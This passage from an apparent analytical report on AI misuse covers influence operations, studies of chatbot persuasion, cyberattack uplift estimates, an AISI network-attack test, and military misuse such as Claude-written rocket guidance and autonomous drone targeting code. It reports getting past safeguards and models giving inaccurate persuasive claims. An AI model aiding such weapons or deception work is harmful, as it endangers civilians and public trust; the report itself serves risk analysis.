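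View counts can also mislead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a Russian operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere or that the media had cited them. The operation's main X account had 172 followers.

The operations that spread furthest used people and institutions that already had an audience. The Central African operation worked through Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017. The operator used Claude to write scripts and posts, score the station's staff and recommend whom to dismiss.

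In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to help them forge documents, which they passed off as leaks, and write scripts for recordings. Some of these falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first disrupted operation that OpenAI had placed in Category Five. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material.

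An Iranian operation from the same report pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure does not show how many people read the articles. The operation's own social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that the campaigns reached more people by placing stories in established media than by using fake accounts.

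The rise from Category Two in 2024 to Category Five in 2026 is weak evidence that AI has made operations more effective. It may instead reflect which operators the companies caught and how early, since an operation banned before it finds an audience scores low.

### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published an account of 399 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a more ambitious system that collects social media data, profiles its targets psychologically and uses a DeepSeek model to write messages for realistic personas, which can adjust to how people respond.

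The documents include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. They also refer to work in Hong Kong and around Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied the allegations, and the researchers had no evidence that the company had run a campaign in the United States.

If the documents are accurate, GoLaxy had combined all four stages into one system by 2025. But these are the company's own documents, and they may describe what it hoped to sell rather than what it had built. The published accounts don't include how many people its personas reached or persuaded. The profiles show an interest in American politicians, but they aren't evidence that GoLaxy influenced them.

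### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Early experiments suggested that personal information would make AI especially persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had access to facts such as its opponent's age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were about 82 per cent higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant.

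A much larger study found that personal information mattered less than other factors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. *Science* published the final version in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

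The study varied the models' size, their post-training, their instructions and what they knew about the participant. Post-training is the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. The average gains, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
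| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

In relative terms, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and instructions by up to 27 per cent. The second model, which the researchers trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, helped small models most. It raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with little computing power could build a persuasive system this way. Training models only to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations brought no significant gain.

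The most persuasive models included many checkable claims in their replies. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values, which psychologists often recommend, worked less well.

As the models became more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In one of the experiments, the same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 per cent. The most persuasive combination of methods produced an estimated average shift of 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of claims inaccurate.

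The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage after controlling for the total number of claims. A propagandist with true facts to use may therefore gain little by inventing false ones.

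### Conversations about candidates

The British study mostly covered policy issues, on which many people have no firm view. In a December 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change opinions about candidates before real elections. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

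The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition voters moved by about 10 points. This may be because American voters already had strong opinions about Trump and Harris. As in the British study, the models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and they were much less effective when researchers barred them from using facts. In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

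Lin and colleagues calculated that the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of typical television advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such comparisons are indirect, because the advertisement figures come from earlier experiments with different participants. The paper argues for testing current models directly against campaign advertisements, and warns that AI is approaching or exceeding people's ability to persuade.

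### A paid participant and someone scrolling a feed

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, who could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee but stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. They had already agreed to consider a political question, and nobody else was competing for their attention. Someone scrolling a feed, by contrast, may look at a post for two seconds and has no reason to answer it.

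This difference matters because talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The message still shifted people's views by about 7 points, but they had agreed to read it.

How much a chatbot campaign changes public opinion depends heavily on how many people agree to talk. A hypothetical campaign might invite a million people to discuss a policy with a chatbot and have one in 1,000 accept. If the conversations moved those people by 9.4 points, the average in the British study, the average across all million people would move by less than one hundredth of a point. The effect also fades, though between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month later, which is a lot for one conversation.

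Surveys also measure what people say minutes after they encounter an argument with no rebuttal. In an election, voters hear from the other side too, and a person who moves from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale may still vote the same way.

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers connected with the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Users gave the AI accounts more than 100 of the marks used to reward persuasive arguments. After the forum's moderators complained about the deception, the researchers agreed not to publish the results. The test shows that AI can persuade people who do not know they are talking to an AI, but these people had asked for arguments.

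The owner of a popular chatbot would have less trouble reaching people than an outside propagandist, since people already ask chatbots political questions. A change to a system prompt, such as the one that made Grok talk about South Africa, reaches everyone who asks the chatbot a question.

### A swarm, or more unread posts?

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors warned in *Science* in January 2026 that results from past operations may be a poor guide to future ones. They expect "swarms" of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, share a goal and vary what they write. Older bots repeat the same text, which makes them easier to detect. Agents in a swarm could join a community, learn how its members talk and test thousands of small variations of a message while a few people supervise.

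On this view, the agents can influence people without winning arguments, because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. Hundreds of accounts that seem independent and agree with each other can create a false impression of consensus. The swarm could also harass critics until they stop posting. It could even fill the web with text that ends up in later models' training data, as some people suspect the Pravda network of doing.

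Some parts of a swarm already exist. The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin used a shared agent platform whose long-term memory included lists of banned words and ways to avoid detection. The Bangladeshi operator's software wrote stories in fixed batches and queued videos months ahead. But Anthropic does not describe agents that coordinated with each other and adjusted to a large real audience, which is the ability central to the warning.

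Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the opposing case in a 2023 article for Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They argued that the web already held far more misinformation than people read. Most people see little of it, and the minority who consume a lot generally seek it out because it suits what they already believe. If demand is the limit, a tenfold increase in supply would mostly add unread posts. They also argued that better fakes would have little extra effect, since crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them, and that there was little evidence for the power of personalised messages.

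The 2026 cases fit this argument well. LKM produced almost 9,000 articles that hardly anyone read. In the British study, using personal information increased persuasion only slightly, which also supports the sceptics, although the large effects of conversation do not. In 2023, few people had measured how persuasive a long exchange with a chatbot could be.

Supporters of the swarm warning can reply that demand is not fixed. People join groups for company or parenting advice, and an agent that has been a helpful member for six months could then bring up politics with people who were not looking for it. Sceptics can answer that this requires sustained attention to every group, and that a swarm would compete with real people, news outlets and other swarms for members' limited time. The dispute depends largely on whether agents can win the trust of people who did not come to talk about politics,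 which neither the company reports nor the survey experiments measure.

### Doubting what is real

Fakes can also do harm when nobody believes them. If people know that anyone can fabricate a recording, a politician caught on a genuine one can call it fake. The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Michigan was AI-generated.

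Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing a scandal as misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Support recovered somewhat when participants had read a written report of the scandal, but the excuse did little when they had seen a video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer, so the excuse may now work better against video.

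Those who worry about AI count this distrust as a harm that measures of reach miss, because even a fake with few viewers can add to it. Simon and colleagues agree that losing trust in accurate news is harmful, but they think exaggerated warnings about AI contribute to the loss. Fakes and exaggerated warnings could both contribute. Warnings are useful when they lead people to check where a video came from, but if they lead people to believe nothing, they make it easier for the politician to deny the genuine recording.

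### What elections can show

Several operations in the 2026 reports targeted elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Anthropic matched one of the Claude-written texts to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Sandu's party kept its majority in the election.

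A month later, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Connolly won with 63 per cent of the vote. The target of the fakes won in both countries, so the fakes did not decide the result, but they may have taken some votes from the winners.

An online campaign can disrupt an election without depending on AI. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. The country voted again in May 2025. The campaign relied heavily on paid influencers and coordinated accounts. How many votes it changed remains disputed.

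Five months before the US midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI published its findings on the Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs. Candidates were debating both subjects, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity and did not connect either campaign to a particular race. We can infer little from this about what other operators did in the autumn.

American parties have used AI more openly. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, published a fabricated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate. It showed him speaking words he had really said to a news outlet, but not on camera. The committee released the video under its own name with a small AI label, though it could still mislead viewers who missed the label.

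Election results are a poor test of whether AI-made misinformation changed votes. Suppose a candidate wins a seat in Congress by 1,000 votes out of 300,000. If 501 of the winner's voters had switched, or about one in 600 of all voters, the other candidate would have won. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it could not detect a change that small. Researchers would have a better chance if they knew which voters had seen the misinformation and could compare them with similar voters who had not. The platforms have records of who saw what but rarely share them.

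## How much does AI add to what malicious actors could already do?

Estimating uplift, the extra harm that AI makes possible, means studying the best alternative available to malicious actors as well as the AI, because a criminal who used a chatbot might have done just as well without it. The same problem arises with election misinformation, since nobody can rerun an election without the misinformation to see whether the result changes.

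### Compared with what?

In 2023, students at MIT took part in an exercise to see whether chatbots could help someone start a pandemic. The chatbots named four pathogens that might cause one and gave instructions for making them, and the resulting paper attracted policymakers' attention. But *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that nobody had tested whether Google would have worked just as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites two later studies that did make the comparison. Neither found that language models gave people significantly better access to such information than the internet did. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but a test of a current model would need the same comparison.

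Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk a technology brings compared with older technology or some other reference point. They ask anyone assessing it to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe existing risks and defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state what remains uncertain. They checked seven earlier studies of open-weight models against this list and found six incomplete. Those six could not by themselves show an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

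How much AI adds depends on what the attacker could use instead. For a teenager with no money, that is probably a search engine. A criminal with money could hire a hacker, and a state has trained staff with specialised software, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early test from June 2023, in which people with different amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources. The study concluded that AI could help both novices and experts at certain stages, especially in tricking people.

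Price is part of the comparison too. Someone with $100 can't hire a hacker who charges $10,000, so AI can provide a lot of uplift even if a professional could do everything it does.

### An attack in four steps

An invented example shows how a small improvement can have a large effect, and why it sometimes doesn't. A gang wants to steal money from companies. It has to enter a company's network, take over an employee's account, reach the payment system and move the money before a bank stops the transfer. If each step succeeds, the chances for the next are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so the chance of completing all four is:

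0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2 per cent

AI could change this in several ways:

| What AI changes | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Doubles the chance at the third step | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Also triples the number of attempts | 300 | 4% | 12 |
| Makes every step certain except the third | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Doubling the success rate of one step doubles the expected number of thefts, and tripling the number of attempts as well multiplies it by six. In the last row, three of the four steps always succeed with AI's help, but four in five attempts still fail at the third step, where AI can't help.

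The gang can make up for a low chance of success by trying more often, but more attempts won't make up for a shortage of something it needs, such as money launderers. If its launderers can handle only two of its twelve thefts a month, the other ten bring in nothing. More attempts also attract more attention from police and security companies, which may lower each attempt's chance of success.

AI may well remove the shortage of skilled people that limits cyber operations. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that this shortage has done the most to keep such operations from having strategic effects. He expects AI to ease the shortage, but to affect the other limits less evenly.

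### Estimates for nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied similar arithmetic to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split an attack's chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. For each scenario, they first estimated the damage without useful AI, mostly using data from before attackers widely used AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. The problems came from two standard tests, one of which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find.

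With the best models of October 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. In some scenarios this was mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others mainly because it made attacks more likely to work or more damaging.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced most of these estimates by playing five invented experts. Nine human cybersecurity experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For that scenario, the human and simulated experts gave similar estimates of the chances of success, but the humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large.

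The simulated experts may also be why AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. They predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and they often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model is more useful for finding where experts disagree, such as over how many new attackers AI will attract.

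### What each kind of evidence misses

Goldstein and Sastry, who worked at Georgetown University and OpenAI, assess misuse in three stages. The first is plausibility, or whether a system can do the harmful thing at all. Testers usually act as attackers and try to make the system do it. If they fail, the system may still be capable of it, because a better-worded request or an extra tool can reveal an ability nobody had noticed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that testers treat a near miss as a sign of danger.

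The second stage, performance, covers how well, reliably and cheaply the system does the job compared with the alternatives. In one field experiment, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written either by people or by AI. Legislators answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often, so someone could plausibly use AI to fake public opinion.

The third stage, observed use, covers who actually misuses the system, for what and how often. Predictions of misuse can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

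The main kinds of evidence suit different stages:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Company threat reports | What real operators did | One company's platform, and cases the company chose |
| Covert tests, such as GAO's | Whether users can get past safeguards | No group working without AI |
| Capability tests | What a model can do | Often no defenders, and no sign of who would use it |
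| Controlled uplift trials | How much AI helps people | Slow, so the models are soon out of date |
| Incident databases | Which harms people have reported | Harms that nobody noticed or reported |

Incident counts also depend on how people classify the cases. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* contradicts itself by naming unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, then classing 81 of its 133 incidents, or 61 per cent, as misuse. Even a reliable count would not measure uplift, because it would not show which incidents would have happened without AI.

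A controlled trial comes closest to measuring directly how much AI helps attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one in which half the participants could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Both groups attempted three complete attacks. The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks.

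A trial that finds no difference in completed attacks is only weak evidence that AI did not help. If AI gets people from the first step of an attack to the third but nobody reaches the fourth, a trial that counts only completed attacks will record no difference. Trials also need to be large when success is rare. If AI doubled the chance of success from 2 to 4 per cent, for example, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

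The models also changed quickly. By June 2026, RAND had published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, based on agents available that April. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. Once an agent can carry out the attack itself, a trial of how well people do with a chatbot no longer measures the main source of uplift.

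Capability tests are quicker to repeat. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category. These results show rapid progress between the two models, but not how either compares with a hired professional.

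### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes an attack on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI calls its hardest yet. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier simulation of a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in.

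AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The results were:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
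| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools without human help, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. A professional would probably charge more than $168 for a single day, so the potential uplift is large for someone who could not afford one.

The conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get past. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter most, because a real company might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity and shut it out. Still, the simulation may be fairly realistic for the many small companies that have nobody watching their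 networks at night.

### More attacks, but familiar ones

On 24 November, a week before AISI published its result, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, was about agent frameworks, programs that direct AI agents through an attack. Security testers designed many of them for legitimate work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the frameworks search more thoroughly than people, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect.

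The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attacks exploited, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This weakens the claim that AI has given attackers new powers, but the uplift could still be large. In the four-step example, tripling the attempts tripled the thefts without any new technique. A forgotten password that nobody would have found for years is much more dangerous if an agent can find it in minutes.

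A rise in attacks that use AI may also be larger than the rise in attacks overall. If a gang that already attacked 50 companies a month starts using agents to attack the same 50, the number of attacks that use AI goes up but the total doesn't change. On 3 November, officials still said they had not seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

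Figures from Japan suggest that total attacks may have risen too. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. AI may have contributed to many of these breaches, but the count can't show how many would have happened without it. A single flaw in a widely used product can also produce hundreds of reports at once.

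The British findings from November and December are compatible because they concern different models. The NCSC first stressed how familiar the attacks were, then a week later, after AISI's result, published a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it can't explain the rise that began in September, and the autumn attacks are a poor guide to what criminals could do with a model that strong.

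### Do open weights add to the risk?

People who want to restrict open-weight models point out that nobody can monitor or recall them. The NCSC's account partly supports them, since it attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But the mention of resellers also supports the other side. If criminals can buy stolen access to closed models, and GAO's testers could get past the safeguards on all four products they tried, keeping weights secret protects the public less than it seems to.

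Defenders of open models add that restrictions have drawbacks too. Kapoor and colleagues note that a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and that researchers need weights for much of their safety work. Open release also prevents a few companies from deciding alone what every model may do. And if everyone depends on the same closed model, a flaw in it affects them all.

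Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned model lets people without skill make them of a chosen person, and it can run on a phone. The researchers judged the added risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

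Later developments have undermined the second verdict. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models in this way, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By late 2026, attackers were running open models inside agent frameworks, and the NCSC's David Chismon expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

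How much an open model adds also depends on how far it trails closed ones. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI's tests found a lag of about four months overall, and about seven on The Last Ones. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Open models were also far cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which might more than make up for a lower chance of success each time.

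Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large increase in risk. A dozen releases that each raised the risk by 10 per cent would more than triple it, although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would show the total increase, but it would not help a developer decide whether withholding the next model would make any difference.

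AISI warns that the lag it measured may not predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in ability. If a seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in about June 2027. AISI's test without safeguards would then be closer to the conditions a real attacker faces.

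## What does this mean for national security and defence planning?

Defence planners have to act on forecasts like this one years before anyone can check them. They judge which states and groups could threaten their country, with what weapons and how soon, then decide which forces and protections to pay for. A new warship can take ten years to design and build, while open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months.

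A threat requires both the intention to attack and the means to do it. Intentions can change quickly, so planners rely heavily on evidence about means. A group that wanted guided missiles used to need a team of specialists, and intelligence agencies could look for the people it hired, the students it sent abroad and the foreign advisers who visited.

### People, time and public information

AI makes clues to a group's capabilities, such as the size of its technical staff, less reliable. If a model can do much of the work of specialists, planners can no longer dismiss a group because it has few engineers. They also have to shorten their estimates of how long a project takes, though usually by less than the model's speed suggests.

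Suppose a missile project needs 24 months of programming, 12 months to build the hardware and 12 months of flight tests, one after another. If AI makes the programming six times faster, the project takes 28 months instead of 48. Even if the programming took no time, the rest would take 24 months. Planners who watch for purchases of parts and for test flights would still get some warning, but an estimate based on the number of engineers could be 20 months too long.

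Armed forces also tend to assume that an enemy will overlook most public information. In January 2018, people noticed that a map published by the fitness app Strava showed soldiers' jogging routes around bases abroad, but somebody first had to think of looking there. An AI agent can check thousands of sources every day, so a photo caption that was harmless when nobody had time to read it may now help an enemy.

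Anthropic's September 2026 report covers attempts to develop conventional weapons, which the company described as a new kind of misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* lists three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

### A failed rocket test in Yemen

A team in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance and control software for three weapons programmes, according to Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026). The weapons were a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a missile with several versions, one of them hypersonic. The software would otherwise have required a team of engineers. Basu adds that the team had separate copies of Claude write code, do research and check one another's work.

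The team test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the team asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and found no evidence that the team had fielded a working weapon. The team did not achieve its goal of 2,000 kilometres.

Anthropic did not name the team, but the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control most of northern Yemen. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026) quotes Hazam al-Assad, a member of the movement's political bureau, who called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the Houthis would rely on open sources to develop weapons. He said they had built up their own modern production during the war.

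If the team did work for the Houthis, Claude's help may matter more for making them less dependent on Iran than for extending the range of their missiles. The Houthis have fired long-range missiles at Israel since 2023, largely with Iranian help. Other countries' navies try to stop that help by intercepting boats that carry missile parts, but they cannot intercept software written in Yemen. The failed test suggests that the team still had a lot to learn, but it tried to learn from the failure by asking Claude to explain it.

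### Drones designed to choose their own targets

A group in Russia used Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of small attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation to engineer an autonomous kamikaze* (2026). A model on board each drone could select a target, including a "person", and detonate the drone without human approval. The developers used captured footage from Ukraine to train software that sorted targets into friendly and enemy, with Russian equipment on the friendly list. If those were the only two categories, the software could not label a farmer's lorry as civilian.

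Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives armies a reason to automate part of an attack. On current Ukrainian drones, an operator picks the target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The Russian developers wanted software to pick the target as well.

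The Insider reports work on software and simulations, but no real flight or attack. The activity began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers operations the company had stopped by August, so it saw at most about three and a half months of work.

Anthropic concluded that the developers were a small freelance group that took civilian and military contracts and had apparent links to a regional university and a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The group claimed funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. An analyst who watched Russia's big arms manufacturers would probably never have heard of it.

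### Handbooks on the US Navy

A user linked to Iran had Claude help build software that collected public information about US naval forces in the region and tracked their positions. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the user assembled the results into "targeting handbooks", which listed American personnel named in the captions of public military photographs, identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, and websites that reveal naval movements. The user also had Claude compile known security flaws in equipment used on ships.

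The user finished the handbooks, so this project got further than the Yemeni rocket. But it is unclear whether Iran used the material in any specific military operation, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). Anthropic did not say who the user was or which ships the handbooks covered. It banned the account and shared what it knew with government authorities.

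Iran's armed forces probably knew much of this already, and an old position is of little use for aiming a missile because a ship at sea moves on within hours. The list of names may be the more lasting problem, since nobody can recall ten years of captioned photographs, whereas a captain can switch off a ship's transponder. An intelligence service could use the names to send sailors deceptive messages or pressure their families.

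### An argument that policy watches the wrong weapons

Khlaaf and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments were paying too little attention to this kind of work. The military term for it is ISTAR, short for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which means finding and tracking targets. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Policymakers have concentrated on the fear that AI will help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
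2. They have therefore chosen controls such as computing thresholds and limits on releasing weights, which do not work well even for that purpose.
3. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for ISTAR, and commercial models contain personal data that can help an enemy do the same.
4. Armed forces that build on commercial models also expose themselves to new kinds of attack.

They conclude that governments may need to keep both military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

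The claim about policy was largely right in 2024 but slightly overstated. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which almost no model had then reached, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. But the order also covered models that could help with serious cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in a law later that year. Companies have since widened their focus. Anthropic now tests its models on targeting and conventional weapons, and has added filters meant to block such misuse.

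Computing thresholds are a poor measure of danger, as Khlaaf and colleagues argue, because they measure the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A government can still use a threshold to decide which few companies to question first.

### Do closed weights still buy time?

Khlaaf and colleagues also think withholding weights is futile, partly because attackers can copy a model by querying it. The distillation campaigns against Claude give this argument some support, but a copy can be much worse than the original at hard tasks.

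Anthropic had several models write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle on a road. Each model could test its code, study what had gone wrong and try again, for 12 launches per trial. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that US officials accuse Moonshot of building partly on Claude's answers, did far worse than Anthropic's best models:

| Share of simulated launches that hit | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
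|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle, easy to see | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

When the vehicle was a dull colour, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8 per cent of launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

These are simulations, which don't fully reproduce the faulty parts and bad weather a real drone faces. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models beat a Chinese rival's. Still, the gap between the models is large enough to suggest that keeping the best models' weights private delays some weapons work, perhaps only by months.

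### Finding people without having memorised them

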